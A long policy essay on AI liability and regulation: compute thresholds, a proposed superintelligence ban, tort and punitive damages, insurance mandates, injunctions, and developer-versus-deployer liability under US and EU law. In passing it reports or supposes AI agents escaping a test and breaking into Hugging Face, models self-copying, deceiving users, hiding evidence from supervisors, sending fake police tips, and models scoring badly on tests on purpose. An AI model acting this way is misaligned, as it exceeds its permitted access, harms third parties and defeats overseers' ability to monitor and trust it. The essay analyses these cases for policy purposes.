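OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day Sanders announced his ban. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). AGI usually means an AI system that can match people at most intellectual work.

Astra is clearly a general-purpose model, so its status under the FRONTIER Act depends on whether its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published the figure, and it stopped disclosing training computation with GPT-4. Astra's training almost certainly exceeded the threshold, because 10²⁶ operations is only about five times the estimate for GPT-4, and 100,000 older chips could reach it in a month. OpenAI's revenue and spending would also make it a very large developer.

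The answer would be less obvious for a smaller model trained on Astra's outputs. Training it might take only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it could still be good at hacking. Outsiders could not easily check this figure, because the company would not have to state it in its registration or its public report on the model. The EU, by contrast, requires developers to record the figure and give it to officials on request. Congress could fix this by adding a line for the figure to the registration form.

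Whether Astra poses a catastrophic risk is harder to settle. OpenAI's finding about Astra's hacking ability makes an autonomous attack foreseeable, but to count as catastrophic, the attack would have to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or seriously injure more than 50 people. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost about $10 billion by a White House estimate, much of it in lost business and recovery work. The bill counts damage to intangible property but not a fall in a company's share price, and it leaves courts to decide how much of a shipping company's losses from a week of disruption would be property damage.

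The Sanders and Casar bill raises a different difficulty. Under the early September wording, Brockman's remark comes close to an admission that Astra qualifies as a superintelligence, since AGI would match people across a broad range of tasks. Under the later wording it does not, because Astra would have to exceed people in most domains. The published descriptions don't settle what counts as a domain, or whether the comparison is with an average adult or a leading expert. If officials tested Astra in 20 fields, and it beat the average adult in 14 but the best specialists in only five, it would count as a superintelligence only if the comparison were with the average adult.

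The list of precursors would be more likely to cover Astra. Astra's hacking ability resembles one of the characteristics Crowell & Moring describes, and METR's May study of deliberate misbehaviour showed that other frontier models already deceive their users. If the capacity to deceive humans is enough by itself, most chatbots would qualify, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. The new department would have to decide how much deception would qualify a system.

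Inspectors with access to OpenAI's records could find out in a day how much computation was used to train Astra, but they could not learn from those records whether Astra exceeds humans "across most domains". Congress would have to name the fields, the tests and the people to compare Astra with. King's proposal to cover models that score highly on official tests would help too, but it would give developers a reason to make their models score badly.

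## Can the threat of lawsuits take the place of prevention?

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, thinks the threat of lawsuits can largely take the place of prevention. On 15 September 2026 he told a House committee that the best way to guarantee AI safety "is that the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, agrees that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, Bloomberg, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

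Bessent also accused the companies of asking for an exemption from liability, but he seems to have confused two requests. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. That waiver apparently concerns antitrust law and would not stop a victim from suing. OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm done by AI, and that bill could stop a victim from suing.

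On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies must report incidents at once and remedy "any and all harm", but did not specify the consequences for failing to do so. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak to support these demands, and that few precedents show how careful an AI company has to be. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reports doubts about whether American law covers rogue agents.

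### Why liability appeals to people who disagree about AI

When an AI company sells its model to a customer, an accident may hurt a stranger who had no part in the sale. Economists call such a cost an externality. The company's prices do not reflect it, so the company has too little reason to avoid it. If courts make the company compensate the stranger, the company bears the cost itself.

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) argues that liability works even when people disagree deeply about the danger. A legislature that licenses AI models has to decide in advance how strict to be, and people who think the risk is tiny will object to the cost. Liability lets the legislature leave that argument unsettled. Companies will pay little if accidents turn out to be rare, as the sceptics expect, and a lot if the pessimists are right.

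Liability also makes use of what the developer knows. An official drafting rules in 2025 might not have known about the monitoring system that OpenAI failed to run on July's tests, but a company that expected to pay for break-ins would have had a reason to use it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, adds that regulators are good at enforcing established safety practices but poor at making companies look for better ones. A company that pays for all the harm it does gains from every improvement in safety.

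That last advantage depends on strict liability, which applies however careful the company was. The economist Steven Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, explains the difference with a simple model. A company spends *x* on precautions, the chance of an accident is *p*(*x*), and an accident does harm *h*. The total cost to society is:

*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion in harm, and its probability is 5% with no precautions, 3% if the company spends $100 million on them, and 2% if it spends $300 million. The expected harm plus the cost of precautions is then $500 million, $400 million and $500 million, so $100 million is the right amount to spend. Under strict liability the company pays for the harm from every accident, so it bears this full cost and spends $100 million. Under negligence it also spends $100 million if the courts set that as the standard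 of reasonable care, because it then owes nothing when an accident happens.

The two rules differ in how many projects they encourage. Each project costs society $400 million, but under negligence it costs the company only $100 million. The company would therefore go ahead with a project worth $200 million, and society would be $200 million worse off. Shavell notes that the same problem affects anything that courts find hard to include in a standard of care, such as research and development.

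Weil points out that when an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He expects courts to ask an AI company whether it used well-established safety methods. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, his summary of his research posted on the forum LessWrong, adds that under current law, declining to build the system does not count as a reasonable precaution. This is a serious gap for superintelligence, because the decision to build it may matter more than how carefully a company does so.

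American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour who must pay if his dynamite throws rubble onto you or his pet tiger bites off your hand, even if he took reasonable care. A court or legislature could put training or deploying an unpredictable AI system in the same category, but it would still have to decide which of the companies involved must pay.

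### Shavell's four factors

Even strict liability may not be enough. Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares lawsuits with safety rules by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Lawsuits have an advantage over preventive regulation when a company understands its risks better than officials do. AI developers know far more than the government about how they train their models and how those models behave in tests. But nobody, including the developers, can calculate the chance that a superintelligence would escape control. A company that wrongly believes its model is safe will not fear a lawsuit over it, and competition gives companies a motive to believe that. Liability can work even if the public disagrees about the danger, but only if the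 developer takes it seriously.

**Ability to pay.** A defendant who cannot pay the damages in full is judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit deters him only up to the amount he can pay. Suppose a precaution costs $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $10 billion on average. But a company that could pay at most $200 billion would save only 1% of that $200 billion, or $2 billion, so it would lose money by taking the precaution.

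Insurance increases the damages a company can pay, but not very far. Weil told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that US agencies use, that would cover 1,000 deaths.

Companies can also arrange to have less to lose in a lawsuit. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small firms had multiplied in hazardous industries as liability for long-term harm grew, which suggests that large firms were moving dangerous work into separate small companies. When Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills that year, Shell and Elf Aquitaine announced that they would cut American shipments in tankers they owned or managed. An AI developer could similarly put its riskiest project in a subsidiary with few assets.

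**The chance of escaping a lawsuit.** Polluters often avoid paying because nobody can trace the pollution to them. In principle, courts can make up for this by raising damages. If the harm is *h* and the chance that a company has to pay is *q*, then damages of *h*/*q* restore the right incentive, so a company that has to pay only one time in four should pay four times the harm when it does.

AI agents that hide evidence of their actions would lower *q*, as would downloaded models that the developer can no longer monitor. Liability can also miss a company that contributed to a harm indirectly. Suppose Meta releases a model openly, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and one of OpenAI's rushed models hurts somebody. Weil accepts that no court could plausibly make Meta pay. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026), Bessent has told the companies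 that "we cannot absolve you of responsibility", but after an extinction there would be no court to hold them responsible, so *q* would be zero and no multiplier would help.

According to Shavell, lawsuits use up a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only after harm occurs, while taxpayers fund a regulator every year. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* gives this as a reason to prefer lawsuits for very unlikely events, though it recognises that lawsuits work badly when companies are too poor to pay. The cost of a regulator matters little for superintelligence, because officials would have only a few companies to watch, and one bad accident could cost far more than watching them.

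Lawsuits therefore work much better for a break-in that costs a firm $50 million than for a disaster that no company could pay for. Shavell concluded that typical accidents between private parties belong mainly to the courts, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct constraints. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that neither method alone reduces risk to the right level and that using both is generally better. A rule can hold every developer to a minimum, including one that expects to go bankrupt before it pays, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives a solvent developer a reason to do more. This is a good argument for keeping liability, as Bessent wants, but it doesn't support his claim that liability makes the rules unnecessary.

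### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. He proposes making companies pay for that risk earlier, through accidents that people survive. Courts normally award compensatory damages, which cover the victim's loss, and sometimes add punitive damages, usually for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would use punitive damages to charge a company for the much worse harm that could have happened.

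His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury then finds that deploying a system this untrustworthy carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

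The calculation needs one more step. Weil's stated aim, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is for companies to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. But a company pays only if the smaller accident happens. If the trial had a 10% chance of going wrong in this way, a $2 billion award would cost the company $200 million on average, a tenth of the risk it had imposed. To charge for the whole risk, the court would have to award $20 billion. In general, the damages should be:

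*D* = *rL*/*a*

Here *r* is the chance of the catastrophe, *L* is the loss it would cause, and *a* is the chance of an accident small enough that someone could sue over it. This is Shavell's multiplier with *a* in place of *q*.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people, and value each life at $10 million. The loss if everyone died would be $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss from the release would be a millionth of that, or $80 billion.

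| Chance of a survivable accident | Damages needed to charge for the whole risk |
|---|---|
| 100% | $80 billion |
| 50% | $160 billion |
| 10% | $800 billion |
| 1% | $8 trillion |

No company could pay $8 trillion. A company that could pay $500 billion in damages and had a 1% chance of causing a survivable accident would expect to pay at most $5 billion. That is the right price for a 1-in-16-million chance of extinction, and the company would pay nothing extra for creating a greater risk of extinction.

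Many experts think the danger is far greater than one in a million. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%. That estimate covers AI as a whole, while a court would have to consider one system at a time. But even a one-in-a-thousand chance comes to $80 trillion in expected harm, which no company could pay even if the smaller accident were certain. Charging a developer part of that amount is still better than charging nothing. A developer that expects to pay $5 billion has a reason to spend up to that much on avoiding it, and some of the precautions would probably reduce the worse risk too.

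Weil expects the objection that juries cannot estimate the chance of a disaster that did not happen. He replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have the advantage of seeing how the system failed. He also told Filan that jury mistakes in individual cases would be acceptable as long as they did not consistently lean one way.

The reply is only partly convincing. A regulator who requires monitoring only needs to believe that it removes enough risk to justify its cost, whereas a jury would have to name a figure, and a tenfold error would change the award tenfold. The errors also would not cancel out, because a company would gain from an award that was $50 billion too low but would lose nothing extra from one that was $50 billion more than it owns.

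American law is a further obstacle. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, which few victims of an AI accident could prove. The Supreme Court warned in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and in the clinical trial the ratio is 200 to 1. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* accepts that no court has based punitive damages on a harm that never occurred, and that legislation is a likelier route. With a statute, companies would also know the rule in advance, whereas the first AI cases could take years to get through the courts. Early notice matters because companies change their behaviour when they expect to pay.

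Weil also conceded, in reply to a commenter on that summary, that his scheme "wouldn't work very well" if developers expect few warning shots. If Barak is right that small failures will come first, companies can expect to pay for some of them. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the dangerous system will behave well until it no longer has to, and its developer will never be sued.

Some companies might respond by preventing the small accidents and leaving the large risk alone. For example, a developer could train a model to stop the petty deceptions that users notice without changing what it would do with real power. To discourage this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small accident would also have made the catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but it requires estimating how much less likely, which is another quantity nobody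 knows how to measure.

### Insurance, caps and shared bills

A government could also require AI developers to carry more insurance as their models gain dangerous abilities. A developer that could not get coverage would not be allowed to deploy. Weil wants this mainly because it brings in a more cautious decision-maker. A founder who thinks the danger is nonsense would still have to pay a premium set by an insurer that stood to lose money. The insurer would also have more reason to be strict than the FRONTIER Act's private inspectors, whom victims could rarely sue.

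The mandate is close to a licence, except that private underwriters would decide who gets one. Some evidence suggests that such mandates work. In a 2019 study, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas law that made oil and gas producers buy bonds or insurance against environmental damage. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, most of them small firms with poor environmental records, and pollution fell sharply.

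Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for the accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when the insurer's supervision outweighs that effect. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a professional interest in the answer. Insurers can inspect clients, charge more for bad practices, refuse cover, and pay for safety research. But they can also underprice the risk to win customers, or help clients avoid liability through box-ticking.

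Trout expects insurers to do the most good with rare, very large accidents that hurt strangers. When products hurt their own buyers, the buyers can go elsewhere, so there is less for an insurer to correct. One example he gave in 2025 was a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. OpenAI's agents did something similar the following July, though with much less damage.

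Trout recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks, but in depth. Ideally, one specialised insurer would serve the few leading developers, as a mutual that they own together. He would forbid pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself. He also warns against a broad, shallow mandate. With shallow coverage, an insurer that has sold a $10 billion policy loses $10 billion whether the accident costs $10 billion or kills everyone, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between the two. Trout also says that "Insurers will never replace the police." Insurance covers accidents and not deliberate crimes, which leaves out a terrorist who uses a model to make a weapon.

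The Price-Anderson Act, which has covered American nuclear accidents since 1957, combines compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. At first each reactor's operator bought whatever private insurance was available, up to $60 million, and the government promised another $500 million. Today operators insure each site for $500 million, and if an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the bill up to a total of about $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who paid any costs above that. The insurers paid out about $71 million after Three Mile Island.

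Weil thinks this would be a bad model for AI. Engineers know how to make a nuclear power station safe and regulators can require it, so the Act's main job is to pay victims. Nobody knows how to make a capable AI system safe, so he wants developers to bear the cost of the worst outcomes, to give them a reason to find out. A cap makes every company judgment-proof by law for damages above the cap. His objection to the cap is persuasive, but it doesn't apply to the rule that operators share one another's losses.

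That rule may have made nuclear power safer. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose inspectors visit each company's plants and grade them. The utilities' mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees gave the companies that name because one more accident could have ruined them all. It is hard to say how much of their cooperation came from sharing the cost of accidents and how much from fear of public opinion or of the regulator.

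Friedman proposes uncapped shared liability for AI. If a frontier company caused a disaster it could not pay for, its rivals would have to cover the rest. Each would owe a share based on its riskiness, which officials could estimate from its computing power, model size and revenue. Because a rival's recklessness could cost them money, the companies would have reason to inspect one another, agree on safety practices and share research on controlling models. They would also have less reason to race.

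If rivals share the bill, the reckless company might be even less careful. Friedman's simplest answer is to make that company spend everything it has before the others owe anything. He admits that this might bankrupt a developer that was close to an important safety discovery, or send its staff and technology to somebody worse. Alternatives include setting a fixed amount the company must pay before its rivals contribute, or treating the rivals' money as a loan.

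His scheme would raise the limit on what victims could collect, but only in proportion to the number of rivals able to pay. If eight companies could each pay $200 billion, the total of $1.6 trillion would cover Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, many times over. But it would cover only a tenth of the $16 trillion that Friedman estimates the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States. A disaster that large would also cut the value of every AI company just when they had to pay. Rivals can't inspect one another's laboratories without permission, so the scheme would need something like the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit. American courts would also struggle to collect from a Chinese developer.

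### Stopping a project in court

A judge can sometimes issue an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, before anybody is hurt. In one American case, a railway sued to stop a company from removing the supports in a mine beneath its track. It argued that the ground might sink and derail a train, and the court agreed that paying damages afterwards would be inadequate when lives were at stake. *Safety and Health Regulation*, which describes the case, adds that such orders are infrequent. In 1981 the Supreme Court of Illinois went further and upheld an order to close a chemical waste dump above an old mine and dig up the waste, because experts had testified that the site was dangerous.

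In September, Kang (2026) asked in the legal news service Law360 whether anyone could use the courts to stop AI developers before a disaster. A claimant could support part of the case with the companies' own statements, such as Amodei's one-in-four estimate and the warnings to investors in Anthropic's draft prospectus.

The closest precedent is discouraging. In 2008 two men asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that a speculative fear of future harm did not entitle them to sue. A judge might take the fear of superintelligence more seriously, because some leading AI researchers share it, whereas physicists had good reasons to dismiss the fear of a black hole. But the claimant would still have to show that harm was likely,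 and the experts would disagree. The judge would then have to decide, without guidance from a statute, how capable a model the company could build.

Injunctions have been easier to get against officials who skipped a required step. In 1984 the activist Jeremy Rifkin and others persuaded a federal judge to block the release of genetically altered bacteria meant to protect potato plants from frost. The NIH had approved the experiment without the proper environmental study that federal law required. An appeals court upheld the order the next year, and the scientists did not release the bacteria until 1987. The judge had to decide only whether the agency had done its job, not how dangerous the bacteria were. An American AI developer needs no approval to train a model, so there is no official decision to challenge. A licensing law would create one, making lawsuits more useful before any harm happened.

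A company that has already suffered a break-in could ask for a narrower court order. Hugging Face, for instance, could have asked a court to forbid OpenAI from running hacking exercises on systems connected to the internet. It could have pointed to an injury that had happened and might happen again, and a judge could easily have told whether OpenAI was obeying the order.

### Laws that reach back

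After a disaster, a legislature may want to punish people whose conduct was legal at the time. The US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing *ex post facto* laws, which make past conduct a crime or increase the punishment for it. People need to be able to find out what is a crime before they act. Congress could not have imprisoned the owner of Massengill in 1938 for selling an untested elixir in 1937. If the Sanders bill became law, prosecutors could not charge a researcher for work finished before then, but they could charge anyone who continued it afterwards.

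The Supreme Court decided in 1798 that the Constitution's ban on retroactive laws covers only criminal law, so Congress has more freedom to make people pay for what they did in the past. It used that freedom in December 1980 to pass the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up toxic waste they had dumped before the law existed, often legally, and no matter how careful they had been. In 1971, a Missouri chemical company had buried drums of waste containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, on a farm. A federal appeals court held the company liable for the cleanup in 1986, but the company had sold its assets in 1974 and distributed what remained to its shareholders.

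Congress's power to apply laws to past conduct has limits. Courts assume that a new law does not apply to the past unless Congress clearly says so. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a requirement that a company pay for retired miners' health care, because the company had left the coal business in 1965. A law on AI accidents could more safely reach back a few years, especially if companies had known it was coming.

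Retroactive liability can pay for repairs, but it does little to prevent harm, since nobody in 1971 could plan for a law that Congress would pass in 1980. Weil's punitive damages would be especially hard to apply retroactively. The Supreme Court wrote in 1994 that doing so would raise "a serious constitutional question", because punitive damages partly serve to punish. To charge a developer for a narrowly avoided catastrophe, Congress would have to pass the law before the near miss.

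## Should the developer or the deployer answer for the harm?

Someone who sues over an AI accident may have several possible defendants. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four: the company that made the model, the cloud provider that hosts it, the company that customised it and deployed it as an agent, and the user who gave the agent its task. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, adds the employee who deploys an agent without the legal department knowing. A court or legislature can make one of them pay or divide the damages among them, and the choice affects who has a reason to be careful.

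### Five tests and three accidents

People who argue about this usually ask who controlled the risk, who knew about it, who profits from the activity, who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, and who can pay. Control and knowledge are the ordinary grounds for blaming somebody. The profit test treats accidents as a business cost that whoever earns the money should bear. Ability to pay matters because a defendant who can't pay damages has little to fear from a lawsuit.

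The idea of looking for the cheapest prevention comes from the law professor Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the "cheapest cost avoider" should bear the cost of an accident, whether or not that party did anything wrong. He and Jon Hirschoff restated the test in 1972 for judges who don't know the costs. A judge need only ask which party was better placed to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on that comparison.

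Suppose a wholesaler tells an agent to collect its rivals' published prices. The agent finds an exposed password, logs in to one rival's system and corrupts its order records, which costs the rival $3 million. Or suppose a developer releases a model that anyone can download, a small software firm strips out its safety training and sells the result, and a criminal uses it to break into a hospital. The July attack on Hugging Face was a real case of a third kind, in which a developer's unreleased model escaped from a test.

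| Test | The wholesaler's agent | The altered model | The escaped test model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the risk? | The developer shaped the agent's behaviour, and the wholesaler gave it access | The software firm, once the developer had chosen to release the model | The developer |
| Who knew of it? | The developer, in general terms | Both | The developer, at least in part |
| Who profits? | Both | Mainly the software firm | The developer |
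| Who could prevent it most cheaply? | It depends on the number of customers | The software firm, if it is willing; otherwise the developer, before release | The developer |
| Who can pay? | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | The developer, up to a point |

Some invented figures show why the number of customers matters. If the wholesaler's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing the $3 million loss, the expected damage is $30,000 a year. The wholesaler could prevent the loss by restricting the agent to approved websites, for $2,000 a year. The developer could prevent it by training the model never to use passwords it finds, for $5 million a year. That comes to $500 per customer if the developer has 10,000 similar customers, which makes the developer the cheapest cost avoider, but $5,000 per customer if it has only 1,000, which makes the wholesaler the cheapest cost avoider.

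Frontier developers have many customers, so Calabresi's test often favours making them answer for a model's general behaviour. Deployers are better placed to deal with risks specific to their own business, such as those from the accounts an agent can open, though they can do less once the agent is running. Krishnan reported that Chris Painter, president of METR, told senators that agents work so fast and do so much that people often can't supervise them in detail.

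The tests conflict most over the altered model. The software firm chose to remove the safeguards but may have no money, while the developer has money but no longer controls the copy. The developer's last chance to act was before release, when it could have foreseen the alteration because safety training is easy to remove. But if developers had to pay for everything strangers later did to their models, few would release them openly, which would end the benefits of open models as well as the harm.

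### Is there sometimes nobody to blame?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines can leave a "responsibility gap". On the usual view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and predict its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine answers for its defects, and the operator answers for ignoring the instructions. But a machine that keeps learning can follow rules that neither of them wrote or could foresee. Matthias thought society would have to give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) describes the same difficulty with agents, whose actions neither developers nor deployers can fully anticipate.

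Critics reply that people can be responsible for an accident without foreseeing exactly how it will happen. The owner of a dog that has bitten before is responsible for letting it off the lead, even if he can't say whom it will bite next. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) reports that the leaders of prominent AI companies have conceded that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from doing things their users never authorised. After that concession, a developer can hardly call an agent's break-in unforeseeable. The philosopher Daniel Tigard went further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies.

 

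The gap probably matters less for compensation than for punishment. Under strict liability, a court can order a company to pay without finding anyone at fault, but a criminal conviction usually requires a guilty mind. Stanciuc reports that Weil worries an agent might do something criminal by human standards and nobody could be held to account under current law.

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a different obstacle, the "problem of many hands". So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson wanted to judge each person by what they contributed and whether they had a good excuse, rather than blame only the person at the top or the whole group. Companies have the same problem. Before the July breach, for instance, different teams at OpenAI each knew only part of what the agents were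 doing.

A court that only wants to make the company pay can often avoid working out who knew what. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let the jury add together what different employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. A court could do the same with what OpenAI's staff knew in May and July. Other courts have been reluctant to use this method to prove a criminal intent that no individual had.

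### How European law divides the burden

The EU's AI Act assigns separate duties to providers, its term for developers, and to deployers. Its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet. When they do, the provider will have to design and test the system to the Act's standards. The deployer will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or adapts an ordinary one to a high-risk use, will take over the provider's duties.

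Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model counts as a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the modification would cost about $4.6 million. The software firm in the hospital example could remove the safety training for as little as $200 without becoming a provider. Although the computation used is a reasonable measure of how much somebody has changed a model, it is a poor guide to how dangerous the change is.

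The AI Act does not give injured people a claim for damages, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer too. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect when a case is too technical for the victim to prove.

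The directive would still do little in two of the three accidents. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they do not use purely for work, so neither the wholesaler's rival nor Hugging Face could claim. The directive also does not cover a model that its developer never puts on the market or supplies to anyone. Patients hurt by the hospital break-in could sue the software firm that altered the model. Unless the original developer had released the model free and outside any commercial activity, they could also try to sue that developer, arguing that safeguards so easy to remove were a defect.

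In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims whose claims depended on proving fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A European company that loses money because of someone else's AI agent therefore relies mainly on national law, and usually has to prove what went wrong inside a model it has no access to.

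### Why American law fits agents badly

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, but older law often makes the deployer responsible first. According to Dickinson Wright, agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so a company can't disown what its software did. Similarly, a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay in 2024 for its website chatbot's bad advice to a passenger, although the airline argued that the chatbot itself was responsible.

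Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove negligence. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, developers or users are liable if their oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard. Many American courts also refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, which could defeat a claim by a company whose main cost was investigating a break-in.

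Product law puts more of the burden on the developer, but judges have disagreed about whether software is a product. In Garcia v. Character.AI, a case over a teenager's suicide, the court let a claim against a chatbot's developer proceed because the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, cites inconsistent rulings on software as a reason for a new statute. Product law also depends on someone selling or distributing the product, so it is a poor fit for OpenAI's unreleased model.

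The most obvious law for a break-in is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which bans intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. But intention is hard to establish here. The wholesaler asked only for published prices, and the developer may not have known that the rival existed. The agent picked its target, but it is not a legal person. A developer could be extremely careless without intending any access.

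According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court's ruling means that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, but its user might. This helps in holding a user liable for sending an agent to break in, but much less when the user had no idea what the agent was doing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) concludes that existing law may offer no clear-cut answer.

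A nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has sued OpenAI anyway, under California's computer-access and unfair competition laws. According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that fell short of its safety standards. These steps are to the company's credit, but OpenAI took them after the breach, so they are little evidence of how careful it was beforehand.

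### Two bills on rogue agents

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make liability depend on recklessness and safeguards instead of intent. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would apply the hacking law to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop either the operator or the developer.

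The operator's test doesn't specify whose recklessness counts. The law normally defines recklessness as a person ignoring a known risk, so an agent can't be reckless in that sense. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley's explanation that users should be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, the wholesaler would probably escape liability if it had given its agent an ordinary task and ordinary access.

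Six days later, Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The wholesaler's rival could then sue the developer without showing that its safeguards were inadequate.

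The Hawley and Murphy bill would impose heavier penalties but covers only hacking. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing, and someone the police investigated because of such a tip might have no claim under the bill. Trahan's draft covers harm done by agents more generally. Her approach is better for an escaped test model, because every test of responsibility points to the developer and arguing about reasonable safeguards only delays payment. OpenAI might lose that argument as well, because it had left a monitoring system unused.

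Strict liability for developers works less well when a deployer has been careless. If the developer always pays, the deployer has little reason to restrict its agent. A legislature can address this by letting the developer recover a share from the deployer after paying the victim. The Future of Life Institute's model product bill would hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares based on each one's actual contribution, according to the group's summary (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Suppose a court blames the developer for 60% of a $10 million loss and the deployer for 40%, and the deployer has only $1 million. Under joint liability, the developer pays $9 million and the victim recovers everything. If each paid only its own share, the victim would get $7 million.

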